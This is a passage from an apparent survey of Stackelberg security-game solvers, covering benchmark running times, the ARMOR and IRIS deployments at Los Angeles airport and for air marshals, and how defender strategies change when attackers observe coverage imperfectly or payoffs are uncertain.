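In 2009, Kiekintveld and colleagues ranked four of these solvers by the games they can represent. DOBSS can represent the most, followed by ERASER-C, ERASER and ORIGAMI, and each solver can represent every game that those after it can. ORIGAMI is limited to ERASER games that meet an extra restriction on payoffs. ERASER-C can represent any ERASER game by treating each target as its own schedule. DOBSS can represent all of these games because a user can write out the full payoff table, if it fits in memory.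 The ranking does not measure the quality of the solutions. ERASER-C, for example, can accept a game and return coverage that no assignment of resources can produce.

### The 2009 running times

Kiekintveld and colleagues used a computer with two 3.2 GHz Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory, and solved the integer programs with the commercial package CPLEX 9.0. Most of their results are averages over 20 random games. For each target, they drew whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100 for the side the outcome favours and between −100 and 0 for the other side.

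With 20 targets and five resources, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average, while ERASER and ERASER-C each took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS needs 310,080 z variables for these games, compared with ERASER's 20 coverage probabilities. DOBSS could not finish games that needed more than about 1 GB of memory, and it reached that limit before its running times became very long.

Another test used three types of resource and schedules that each covered two random targets. DOBSS completed only three of the games with 20 targets, and ERASER-C was again much faster. But ERASER-C solved an easier problem, because it found only coverage probabilities, while DOBSS found probabilities for real assignments.

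ERASER solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 resources in 13.3 minutes, and ORIGAMI solved them in seconds. ORIGAMI was faster than ORIGAMI-MILP in tests with up to 40,000 targets and 1,000 resources. In a single run with 1,000,000 targets and 10,000 resources, ORIGAMI took 1.51 hours. The later versions of ORIGAMI that use binary search or medians should be much faster.

The times for the largest games must have been measured without the step that turns coverage into assignments, because the linear program that Kiekintveld and colleagues used for that step would have been far too large. Comb sampling would have avoided this problem.

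They also tested the solvers on data from Los Angeles airport and on two air-marshal problems, each covering a week of flights.

| Game | Assignments | DOBSS | Compact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, six canine units | 784 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s (ERASER) |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 s | 0.09 s (ERASER-C) |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | out of memory after 435.6 s | 1.57 s (ERASER-C) |

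The researchers used real flights but invented the payoffs and the details of the marshals. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of the same game, so the table does not show how times vary between games. The compact solver saved less than a second on the airport problem, but DOBSS could not produce a schedule for the larger air-marshal problem.

### DOBSS with one attacker type and with several

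All the 2009 games had a single attacker type, whereas Paruchuri and colleagues designed DOBSS for several. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) found in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that even the baseline method can be faster than DOBSS when there is only one type. They averaged their results over 30 random games for each setting.

| Targets | Resources | Attacker types | ERASER-C | DOBSS | Multiple LPs |
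|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.673 s | 13.84 s | 4.89 s |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.044 s | 11.74 s | 3.06 s |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.244 s | 0.524 s | 5,138 s |

With four attacker types, DOBSS was almost 10,000 times faster than the baseline and took about twice as long as ERASER-C. These games have only ten assignments, so listing them all adds little to DOBSS's running time. ERASER-C's advantage over DOBSS is greatest when the defender has many resources, while DOBSS's advantage over the baseline comes from having several attacker types.

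The airport's own games had four attacker types. Pita and colleagues timed DOBSS on seven of them, taken from a week of canine patrols. Each had 784 assignments and eight attacker actions, including not attacking. DOBSS solved the games within 80 seconds on average. The multiple-LP method could solve games with two types within the 20-minute limit, but not games with three.

### Where the hard games lie

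Running time also depends on the number of resources the defender has (deployment) relative to the number beyond which more would not help (saturation). Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012), in *A Study of Phase Transitions in Security Games*, call this the *deployment-to-saturation ratio*. If each resource covers one target, saturation equals the number of targets.

The idea comes from research on satisfiability, the logic problem mentioned earlier. As the number of clauses per variable increases, random formulas change abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. In the standard version of the problem, this happens at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and the hardest formulas lie near that point.

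To look for a similar threshold, Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe asked whether the defender can get a payoff of at least D*, which they set to the median optimal payoff in games with a ratio of 0.5. As the ratio rose from 0 to 1, the share of games where the defender could reach D* jumped from near 0 to near 1 at a ratio of about 0.5. Running times for eight algorithms peaked at about the same ratio.

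D*, the target payoff, is defined as the median for games with a ratio of 0.5, so half of those games must reach it. This definition determines where the jump occurs, and a different target payoff would move it. The running times are better evidence because the solvers did not use D*.

For solvers that list assignments, the peak near 0.5 occurs because the number of ways to choose m of n targets is greatest when m is about half of n. With 15 targets, two resources allow 105 assignments, while seven or eight allow 6,435. ERASER's program is the same size however many resources there are, so its peak must have another cause. Even at that peak, ERASER took only 1.8 seconds to solve games with 75 targets, 37 resources and two attacker types.

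Other results suggest that difficulty does not always peak at a ratio of 0.5. In Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues' games with 30 targets and eight attacker types, ERASER took about 40 times as long with 8 patrols (a ratio of 0.27) as with 22 (0.73). These times would be similar if difficulty fell evenly on both sides of 0.5.

Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe point out that researchers had mostly tested their solvers at low ratios. The published comparison of HBGS with DOBSS, for example, used ratios between 0.10 and 0.20. By the same measure, the 2009 comparison of ERASER with DOBSS reached 0.25 at 20 targets, and the games with 3,000 and 1,000,000 targets had ratios of about 0.01. Such low ratios may be realistic for air marshals, who can protect only a small share of flights, but tests at these ratios provide little evidence about the solvers' worst-case performance.

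The study also found that optimisation helps most at intermediate ratios of resources to targets. The researchers compared ERASER with a simple rule that picks the targets the attacker values most, twice as many as there are resources, and spreads the resources evenly over them. With 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, ERASER's advantage was 5.07 at a ratio of 0.5 and 0.21 at a ratio of 1. At 0.5, the simple rule spreads the resources over every target, so the 5.07 is ERASER's advantage over uniform coverage.

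### Random games and realistic ones

Much of the reputation of all these solvers comes from tests on random games, which can make the defender's task look too easy. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, prove this for games in which an attack on a covered target gives both sides 0. In an attack on an uncovered target, the attacker gains a random amount between 0 and 1, and the defender loses an independent random amount in the same range. With R resources and T targets, each protected separately, the defender's expected loss is at most of the order of 1/√(RT).

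With 3,000 targets and 25 resources, ORIGAMI can lower the attacker's best payoff to about 0.87, which leaves roughly 380 targets tied as the attacker's best choice. The defender can steer the attack to whichever of them matters least to her. If her losses are independent and random, the smallest of 380 averages less than 0.003, so she loses almost nothing. In a real city, a crowded station is likely to be valuable to both sides, which makes steering much less effective.

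Realistic tests are difficult because security agencies keep their target values secret. The tool GUARD builds games from public data instead. For its wildlife games, Krever and colleagues used tracking data from six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. For its city games, they combined maps of New York's infrastructure with census data, so that a hospital in a densely populated block has a higher value than one in a sparsely populated block. Targets close to an escape point are also worth more to the attacker.

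The table compares these games with versions that have random target values. "Options" means the number of targets or assignments that have positive probability in the optimal plan.

| Game | Defender's payoff, realistic | Defender's payoff, random | Options, realistic | Options, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, single targets | −0.390 | −0.298 | 6 | 5.0 |
| City, single targets | −0.429 | −0.214 | 11 | 7.5 |
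| Park, longer schedules | −0.207 | −0.253 | 9 | 1.7 |
| City, longer schedules | −0.408 | −0.013 | 14 | 1.0 |

Random values made the defender look better off in three of the four cases. They also led to simpler plans, and in the city with longer schedules she no longer had to randomise. That game took 838 seconds to solve with realistic values and 116 seconds with random ones.

These games are small, with 10 targets in the park and 23 in the city, and their values come from the researchers' formulas. Krever and colleagues also warn that some targets may be out of the patrols' reach, which makes the attacker's choice trivial. They solved all the games in the table with multiple linear programs, so the results do not show how DOBSS, ERASER or ASPEN would rank on realistic data.

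### A general-purpose alternative

A user can now compute a plan for a simple game without specialised software. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents BLVPY, a Python package for *bilevel programs*, which are optimisation problems that contain another optimisation problem, as the defender's problem contains the attacker's. The paper uses BLVPY to specify a security game in fewer than 20 lines of code.

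BLVPY replaces the attacker's problem with its optimality conditions, including the complementary slackness condition that DOBSS enforces with binary variables. It first allows a small violation of this condition, then shrinks the allowed violation step by step, solving an ordinary nonlinear problem each time. This avoids branching, but the resulting plan may be only locally optimal. Starting from several random points makes a good plan more likely but does not guarantee one.

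In Zhu and Boedecker's example, the defender also incurs a penalty that grows with the square of each coverage probability. On one random game, the plan from BLVPY reduced her expected loss by about 80 per cent compared with uniform coverage. Krever and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect such a large gain in practice. This game is also easy to solve exactly, because the baseline method still works if the linear program for each target is replaced with a small convex one.

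### ARMOR and IRIS

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), the system at Los Angeles airport, used DOBSS as its solver. The police began using ARMOR for vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and for canine patrols that November. It created a separate game for each time slot and calculated payoffs with formulas that the police helped design, based on factors such as passenger numbers.

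Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint at a given time, and the software warns them if the change conflicts strongly with the optimal probabilities. Frequent changes would undo the optimal plan, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues report that officers chose not to change the schedules. They did object to an early version that planned canine patrols in too much detail, and preferred schedules that left them some freedom.

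IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) assigns air marshals to international flights. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues chose ERASER-C because DOBSS could not handle a problem of this size. Entering four payoffs for each of the 2,571 flights in one test week would have taken 10,284 entries. IRIS instead calculates the payoffs from attributes such as the destination and the number of passengers, which took only 114 entries. ERASER-C produced a schedule in less than 15 minutes, even with 500 marshals.

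The Federal Air Marshal Service was reviewing IRIS in December 2008 and began piloting it in October 2009. Accounts differ on which solvers later versions of ARMOR and IRIS used. In 2010, Jain, Tsai and colleagues wrote that both used ERASER-C. In 2012, Tambe, Jain and colleagues wrote in *Game Theory for Security* that ARMOR used DOBSS and IRIS used ASPEN. They wrote that ASPEN scheduled thousands of flights a day, far more than the 200 targets in its published tests.

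### Evidence of an effect

Simulations suggest that the optimal plans could make a large difference. Using the airport's actual canine games, Jain, Tsai and colleagues found that three units with an optimal plan gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six units with uniform coverage gave −1.47. For air marshals, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues used invented payoffs and found that the defender's payoff was 19 per cent lower with uniform coverage than with the optimal plan, and 9 per cent lower with coverage in proportion to the attacker's payoffs. Both simulations assumed an attacker who behaves exactly as the model predicts. The optimal plan was therefore certain to do best, and the simulations show only how large its advantage would be if the model were right.

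A comparison with the airport's previous practice is more informative. Officers had rotated the checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes, never using the same one on two consecutive days. Jain, Tsai and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. The defender did better with the optimal plan than with a fixed cycle or uniformly random choices that followed the same no-repeat rule.

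The main field evidence is the number of offences police detected at the checkpoints. They recorded four drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full calendar year. Firearm offences also rose. In January 2009 alone, police found weapons on seven occasions, including 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle in a single vehicle stop.

This is weak evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer. Jain, Tsai and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints changed over the period and that they could not control for many other factors. More checkpoints would find more offences regardless of how the police chose their locations. Drivers carrying drugs may also not have known where checkpoints were likely to be, as the model assumes attackers do. And if ARMOR deterred offenders who did watch the checkpoints, it would have reduced detections.

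Police leaders praised the system, and one told a congressional committee in 2008 that the airport was safer partly because of it. The air marshal service did its own evaluation of IRIS and concluded that it met the service's requirements, but did not release the details. Jain, Tsai and colleagues consider continued use perhaps the most conclusive evidence of the systems' merits. Continued use is good evidence that the software was practical and saved staff time, but users could value it for those reasons whether or not it prevented attacks.

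A controlled trial would be very difficult because the police would have to alternate between old and new schedules for months at a time while passenger numbers, the economy and attackers' behaviour stayed the same. An attacker who saw the schedules alternate would also respond differently than to a single lasting policy. Since attacks are rare, there might be none under either schedule, even in a long trial. Laboratory experiments with people playing the attacker avoid some of these problems.

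Effects are easier to measure in fare inspection because evasion is common. In 2012, according to Tambe and colleagues, the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department was testing a related system, TRUSTS, on the city's metro, which had about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. The department planned to measure the revenue its patrols recovered.

At that time, ARMOR and IRIS were both still in use, the US Coast Guard was using PROTECT in Boston and New York, and the Transportation Security Administration was testing GUARDS at an undisclosed airport. Unlike the solvers compared here, PROTECT did not assume that the attacker always chooses the best target. This account is too old to show whether any of these systems is still running in 2026.

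## When the attacker cannot observe the coverage

The solvers compute the best plan against an attacker who knows every coverage probability, but some attackers won't. Surveillance takes time and risks arrest, undercover officers are hard to spot, and an attacker may have no insider to ask. If he strikes without knowing the plan, the defender's choice cannot influence his, and the two sides in effect move at the same time. The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium rather than a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE).

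The leader's best commitment can differ from her Nash equilibrium strategy. In the earlier game with two rows and two columns, her best commitment is to play row 1 two thirds of the time, but in the Nash equilibrium she always plays it. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in many security games the defender's optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so she can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

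### Why the same plan is often right in both cases

The proof begins by turning the security game into a zero-sum game. The attacker keeps his payoffs, and the defender's payoffs become their negatives. This leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged but changes how much the defender gains by covering each target. To correct for this, suppose the attacker strikes target t with probability a(t) in the original game. In the zero-sum game, he strikes it with a probability proportional to

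a(t) · (Dᶜ(t) − Dᵘ(t)) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))

Extra coverage of t is worth a(t) · (Dᶜ(t) − Dᵘ(t)) to the defender in the original game. The rescaling makes it worth a proportional amount in the zero-sum game, so she ranks her plans in the same order in both games. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when the rescaled pair is an equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

In the four-target example with one resource, the defender's Nash strategy is again the coverage (9/17, 7/17, 1/17, 0). The attacker strikes targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 6/19, 4/19 and 9/19. Extra coverage is then worth 36/19 per unit to the defender at each of these targets, so she has no reason to move any. In the zero-sum version, the attacker's probabilities become 4/17, 5/17 and 8/17, and the defender's coverage stays the same.

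Two facts about zero-sum games now carry over to security games, even those with schedules. First, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best payoff. Second, the equilibria are *interchangeable*, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. She therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium he is playing.

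The last step is to show that every SSE strategy is also a minimax strategy, and therefore a Nash strategy. The proof assumes that every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, so that the defender can lower the coverage of one target without affecting the others. Suppose an SSE plan gave the attacker more than his minimax payoff. The defender could start from a minimax plan and lower the coverage of every target in the SSE plan's attack set until each was worth slightly more to him than the minimax payoff. These targets would then be the attacker's best choices, but each would be worth less to him than under the SSE plan. They would therefore have more coverage than under that plan, and the defender would do better whichever one he attacked. This contradicts the optimality of the SSE plan.

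The condition always holds when each resource covers one target, as with the canine teams at Los Angeles airport. It fails for air marshals, who must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

The defender's payoff can still depend on whether the attacker observes her coverage. In the four-target example, she gets −2.82 if he does, because she can induce him to attack target 1. If he cannot observe it and plays his Nash strategy, she gets −72/19, or about −3.79. No other coverage would do better against that strategy, so the lower payoff comes from his inability to observe her plan.

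### When there is only one optimal plan

Korzhyk and colleagues also proved that the defender has only one minimax strategy if her resources are identical, each resource covers one target, and the attacker's payoff for hitting a covered target never equals his minimax payoff. This strategy is then her only Nash strategy and her only SSE strategy. In the four-target example, the attacker's minimax payoff is 80/17 and his payoff for hitting any covered target is 0, so the defender's strategy is unique.

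In such games, a solver such as ORIGAMI can find the optimal commitment just by minimising the attacker's best payoff. This is not enough if there are several minimax strategies, as Korzhyk and colleagues show with an example.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
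| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the defender has two resources that can each cover any target. She cannot hold the attacker below 3, because he gets that much from target 2 even when it is covered. To hold him to 3, she must cover target 2 fully and target 1 with probability at least 2/3. The coverage (1, 1, 0, 0) does this, but he then attacks target 2 and she gets −2. With (2/3, 1, 1/3, 0), target 1 is also worth 3 to him, and an attack there gives her 9.67. Both plans are Nash strategies, but only the second is an optimal commitment. ORIGAMI avoids the first because it keeps the attack set as large as possible.

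When resources follow schedules, there are often several optimal plans. Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints*, choose among them by comparing how well each protects the defender if something forces the attacker away from his first choice. In one of their zero-sum games, a single resource can cover targets 1 and 3 together, target 2 alone or target 3 alone. The defender loses 3 if target 1 or 2 is attacked while unguarded, and 6 if target 3 is.

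If the defender uses each schedule a third of the time, she expects to lose 2 wherever the attacker strikes. If she uses the first schedule two thirds of the time and the second one third, she still expects to lose 2 at targets 2 and 3, but only 1 at target 1. The second plan is better because she expects to lose the same amount against an ideal attacker and less if he has to settle for target 1. For zero-sum games, Wang and colleagues' algorithm finds the best plan in this sense by solving at most on the order of n³ linear programs, where n is the number of targets.

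### Schedules that the defender cannot split

The optimal commitment and the Nash strategy can differ greatly when the defender must use whole schedules. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with the payoffs in the table above and one resource that covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Let x be the probability that it covers the first pair. The attacker then expects 5 − 3x from target 1 and 4 − x from target 2. He never prefers target 3 or 4, because they are worth at most 1 to him.

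The defender would much rather face an attack on target 1 than on target 2. An attacker who observes her coverage is willing to strike target 1 as long as x is at most 1/2, so her optimal commitment is x = 1/2, which gives her 9.5. Half the time her resource guards targets 3 and 4, which nobody would attack, because this is the only way to keep target 1 attractive enough. If the attacker cannot see her plan, guarding those targets achieves nothing, and her only Nash strategy is x = 1. He then attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

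The defender may not know whether the attacker can observe her coverage. If he cannot, choosing x = 1/2 instead of x = 1 lowers her payoff by 0.5, whichever of the first two targets he strikes. If he can, choosing x = 1 instead of x = 1/2 lowers it by 11.5. In this game, x = 1/2 is therefore the better of the two plans if the chance that he is watching is more than 1 in 24.

To see how often the plans differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings. They computed an SSE strategy for each game and used a linear program to check whether any attacker strategy would make it part of a Nash equilibrium. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, the check failed in fewer than 6 per cent of games. The share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew, presumably because more schedules give the defender more ways to adjust one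 target's coverage. This is encouraging for air marshals, who have many short schedules to choose from. But the tests did not measure how much the defender loses when the strategies differ, and that loss can be arbitrarily large.

For games in which the SSE and Nash strategies differ, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker observes the coverage with a known probability. If an SSE strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy of the larger game at any probability. Otherwise, the larger game's solution may be neither an SSE nor a Nash strategy of the original game.

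Korzhyk gives an example, not itself a security game, in which the follower observes the leader's commitment 99 per cent of the time. The leader has two actions and does equally well by committing to play the first with probability 8/9 and the second with probability 1/9, or the reverse. If she always made the same commitment, a follower who could not observe it would expect it, and she would gain by secretly switching to the other. In the only equilibrium, she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two commitments, and the follower sees her choice when he can observe it.

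Korzhyk's algorithm for such games starts with a few possible commitments and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to them. It then adds the leader's best commitment against the follower's equilibrium strategy and repeats until no new commitment would raise her payoff. In his experiments, the algorithm needed to generate very few commitments.

### Several attacks at once

If the attacker can strike several targets at once, the defender's best plan against an attacker who observes the coverage can differ from her best plan against one who doesn't, even when her resources have no schedules. This happens when she badly wants him to avoid a target, but a guard there would do little to limit the damage once he attacked. A guard there can deter him if he is watching, but otherwise she will put the guard where it reduces the damage most.

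In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one resource and three targets.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −11 | −10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Against a single attack, coverage of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) is both the defender's optimal commitment and her Nash strategy. It is still her optimal commitment against two attacks, because it makes the three targets equally attractive and lets her steer the attacks to targets 2 and 3, for a total expected payoff of −5. If the attacker cannot observe the coverage, guarding target 1 is a waste, and her only Nash strategy is (0, 1/2, 1/2). He then attacks target 1 and one of the other two, and her total expected payoff falls to −12.5.

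In the random games, the share in which the SSE strategy was not a Nash strategy was much larger with two attacks than with one, across a wide range of settings. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the SSE and Nash strategies still coincide if the optimal commitment is the same as against a single attack and multiplying the attacker's Nash probabilities by the number of attacks leaves none above 1. The four-target example meets both conditions for two attacks, with doubled probabilities of 12/19, 8/19 and 18/19.

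In zero-sum games, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same no matter how many targets the attacker strikes. Clanin and Bhattacharya cite earlier work that finds Nash equilibria of such games in linear time when each resource covers one target and the attacker gains nothing from striking a covered target.

### Whether the defender can steer the attacker

Even an attacker who observes the coverage perfectly may not break ties in the defender's favour, and the opening section showed that rigid schedules can prevent her from making him prefer the target she wants. Guo and colleagues call a target *inducible* if some commitment makes it the attacker's only best response. They test target t with a linear program that chooses a commitment and a number u:

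maximise u

subject to the attacker's expected payoff from t being at least u higher than from every other target.

The target is inducible if the maximum is above zero. This formulation does not cover targets that the attacker can never tell apart because they have the same payoffs for him and the same schedules. Guo and colleagues treat such targets as a group and assume that he attacks the one that is worst for the defender.

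In the opening section's example, one resource covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The maximum for target 2 is therefore 0, so target 2 is not inducible.

To find the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender removes all such targets and computes an ordinary SSE for the rest. Existing algorithms such as ASPEN can compute this SSE, and in Guo and colleagues' tests the whole computation took about as long as finding an SSE of the original game.

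Ignoring the problem can greatly reduce the defender's guaranteed payoff. Guo and colleagues construct games with n targets in which the SSE plan guarantees the defender only 1/(n − 1), while another plan guarantees 1/2. In random games with 100 targets and one resource, only 15 to 30 per cent of targets were inducible. Guo and colleagues warn that an agency that uses SSE payoffs to decide how many patrols to buy could buy too few.

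Steering also depends on how precisely the attacker knows the coverage. In the opening section, the defender made target 1 strictly more attractive by lowering its coverage from 0.40 to 0.39. If the attacker estimates a coverage probability of 0.4 from n daily observations, his standard error is √(0.24/n), which falls to 0.01 only after 2,400 days, more than six years.

### Attackers who watch for a limited time

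Most real attackers probably know something about the coverage without knowing it exactly. Korzhyk and colleagues describe an older debate about such cases. In 1995, Bagwell questioned whether committing to a definite action has any value if the follower observes it imperfectly, but later work found that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy keeps her advantage.

An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, model an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's plan, observes her complete assignment on a fixed number of days, updates his belief by Bayes' rule and then attacks. Suppose there is one resource and n targets, and he initially considers all plans equally likely. After τ days, he estimates a target's coverage as

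(days on which it was covered + 1) / (τ + n)

More surveillance does not always help the attacker. In one zero-sum game, the defender has one resource and loses 1 from an unguarded attack on target 1 and 0.99 from one on target 2. The table shows her best plan for different amounts of surveillance.

| Days observed | Coverage of target 1 | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.497 |
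| 2 | 0.61 | 0.469 |
| Full knowledge | 0.50 | 0.497 |

After one day of observation, the attacker always strikes the target he saw unguarded. If he observes for two days and sees each target guarded once, he considers them equally well protected and strikes target 1 because it is slightly more valuable. The defender can exploit this by giving target 1 more coverage.

The first row shows how much these results depend on the attacker's initial belief. With no observations, he assumes that each target is covered half the time and attacks target 1, so the defender always guards it. A Nash attacker also observes nothing, but he works out what a sensible defender would do and leaves her with an expected loss of 0.497.

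An and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness. They used random games with five targets, one resource and payoffs between −100 and 100. The defender's average payoff under the SSE plan was 49.3 lower than under the best plan for the attacker's actual number of observations when he observed for one day, and 26.2 lower when he observed for ten. But by default the attacker's initial belief carried as much weight as 55 days of observations, so seeing a target covered on all ten days would raise his estimate of its coverage only from 20 to 32 per cent. The SSE plan does poorly against someone who learns so little. Its disadvantage was smaller when the attacker's initial belief was based on a zero-sum version of the game, and the best plan approached the SSE plan as the number of observations grew.

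The defender also has to estimate how long the attacker will watch. When she planned for ten days and he watched for five, she lost 8.2 on average, much less than the 35.9 she lost with the SSE plan. Planning for too few days was riskier. When she planned for one day and he watched for ten, she lost 41.0, more than with the SSE plan.

The method is also hard to scale. Its program is non-convex, so a solver may miss the optimum. The program also needs a term for every possible tally of observed assignments. Five assignments and ten days of observation give 1,001 tallies. With the 784 assignments in the Los Angeles canine games, three days would give about 81 million.

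In a later model, the attacker pays a fixed cost for each observation and then decides whether to keep watching or attack. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, by An, Brown and colleagues, proves that he must eventually stop watching, because each new observation changes his belief less than the one before. In the four-target example, suppose he initially considers all plans equally likely and each observation costs him 0.5. After 16 observations, another one could improve his expected payoff by at most 10/21, or about 0.48, so he attacks.

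The attacker's decision to stop watching depends only on his belief and costs, not on the defender's true plan. The defender can therefore work out his stopping rule first, by reasoning backwards from the longest possible surveillance, and then choose her best plan against it. She no longer has to guess how long he will watch, but she must know his initial belief and the cost of each observation.

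## When payoffs are uncertain or the attacker does not optimise

The optimal commitment depends on predicting which target the attacker will choose, and a small error in his estimated payoffs can make that prediction wrong. In the four-target example with one resource, the optimal coverage leaves the attacker indifferent between targets 1, 2 and 3, but the defender gets −2.82 if the attacker chooses target 1 and −5.29 if he chooses target 2.

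Suppose the attacker gains 8.1 from an unguarded attack on target 2, not 8 as the defender assumed. Target 2 is then worth 4.76 to him and target 1 only 4.71, so he attacks target 2. If the defender had known about the error, she could have drawn him back to target 1 by lowering its coverage by less than 0.01, which would have reduced her expected payoff by about 0.04. But she doesn't know in advance which payoffs are wrong or by how much. If she can list a few possible sets of payoffs, she can treat each one as an attacker type and use DOBSS. Other methods handle errors that can take any value within a range.

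### Payoffs within intervals

Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume that the defender knows only a lower and an upper limit for each of the attacker's payoffs. Let A⁻(t, c) and A⁺(t, c) be his expected payoff from target t when his payoffs there are at their lower and upper limits. Whatever the true payoffs, he can get at least

R = maxₜ A⁻(t, c)

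He might therefore attack any target with A⁺(t, c) ≥ R. These targets form the *potential attack set*, and the defender chooses the coverage that maximises her lowest expected payoff over this set.

The algorithm runs a binary search over the payoff D* that she wants to guarantee. To test a value of D*, it considers each target in turn as the one that determines R, and calculates the least coverage needed:

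1. It gives that target just enough coverage for an attack there to bring the defender D*, which is (D* − Dᵘ(t)) / (Dᶜ(t) − Dᵘ(t)), or zero if this is negative. This fixes R.
2. It gives every other target the smaller of two amounts: enough for an attack there to bring D*, or enough to push A⁺(t, c) below R so that no attack comes.
3. It adds coverage wherever A⁻(t, c) would otherwise exceed R.
4. If the total is at most the number of resources, D* is achievable.

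The paper's printed coverage formulas contain an extra "1 −", which gives the share of time a target is uncovered instead of covered.

Suppose that in the four-target example, each of the attacker's uncovered payoffs could be up to 0.5 higher or lower than the defender's estimate. To guarantee −3.5, she needs coverage of 0.417 at target 1 and 0.348 at target 2, which together take less than her one resource. Guaranteeing −3 would take 1.08 resources. Her best guarantee is therefore between the two, and coverage of (0.479, 0.419, 0.102, 0) guarantees −3.13. Target 1 is then worth at least 4.95 to the attacker, and no other target is worth more than 4.94. If her estimates are exactly right, this plan gives her 0.30 less than the original plan, but under the original plan, errors of up to 0.5 could lower her payoff by 2.47.

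The algorithm runs in O(n² log(1/ε)) time for n targets and a tolerance of ε. In tests, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a mixed-integer program took for 300 targets.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also used intervals to approximate games in which the attacker's payoffs follow a probability distribution. They centred each interval on the mean and set its width to a multiple of the standard deviation. With uniform distributions, this beat a slower method based on thousands of sampled attackers, but it did slightly worse with normal distributions. The strategy that was optimal for the average payoffs did poorly in every test. But the best multiple varied with the game, and they picked it separately for each setting.

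Yin and Tambe sample from the distributions, treat each sample as an attacker type and solve the resulting game with HUNTER. Their method outperformed robust solvers in games with random errors. It should have an advantage there, because it maximises the defender's average payoff over the distributions, while robust solvers optimise for the worst case.

### Errors in carrying out and observing the plan

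The defender may also fail to deliver the coverage she planned, for example because a canine unit leaves its terminal for an urgent cargo inspection. The attacker may misjudge the coverage, perhaps by mistaking a passing car for a patrol. Yin, Jain and colleagues model both kinds of error in *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*. The actual coverage of each target can differ from the plan by up to α, and the attacker's estimate can differ from the actual coverage by up to β.

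Their example has one resource and two targets that the attacker values equally. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is covered and 0 if it is not, while an attack on target 2 gives her 0 or −10. Covering each target half the time leaves the attacker indifferent, and the defender gets 5 on average if he chooses target 1. If he slightly underestimates the coverage of target 2, he attacks it instead and she gets −5 on average.

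With observation errors of up to 0.1, the defender should cover target 1 just under 40 per cent of the time and target 2 just over 60 per cent. Target 1 then always looks more attractive to the attacker, and the defender's payoff is about 4. If the errors are in execution instead, the same plan guarantees her only about 3, because actual coverage of target 1 could fall to 30 per cent. The two kinds of error therefore need separate limits.

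Yin and colleagues' solver, RECON, uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the plan with the best worst-case payoff for the defender. It identifies every target that could look best to the attacker given both errors, then assumes that he attacks the one that is worst for the defender. With 80 targets and errors of up to 0.1, RECON guaranteed a payoff of −0.7 on average, while the worst case under ERASER's plan was −8.0. Errors of only 0.01 reduced ERASER's payoff from 2.9 to −7.0 in the worst case. These figures overstate the likely loss from random errors, because they describe the case in which the errors combine in the most damaging way.

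RECON is much slower than the interval algorithm. It took 3,948 seconds on the games with 80 targets and errors of up to 0.1, although a faster method for finding good starting solutions cut this to 22 seconds.

### Combining the uncertainties

A plan that allows for one kind of error can still fail because of another. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, combine errors in payoffs, execution and observation with uncertainty about how the attacker decides. In their general form, the defender solves

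max over c, min over q in L(c), of Σₜ q(t) · D⁻(t, c)

Here q(t) is the probability that the attacker chooses target t, and D⁻(t, c) is the defender's expected payoff after the worst possible execution error. L(c) is the set of all attacker responses the defender considers possible.

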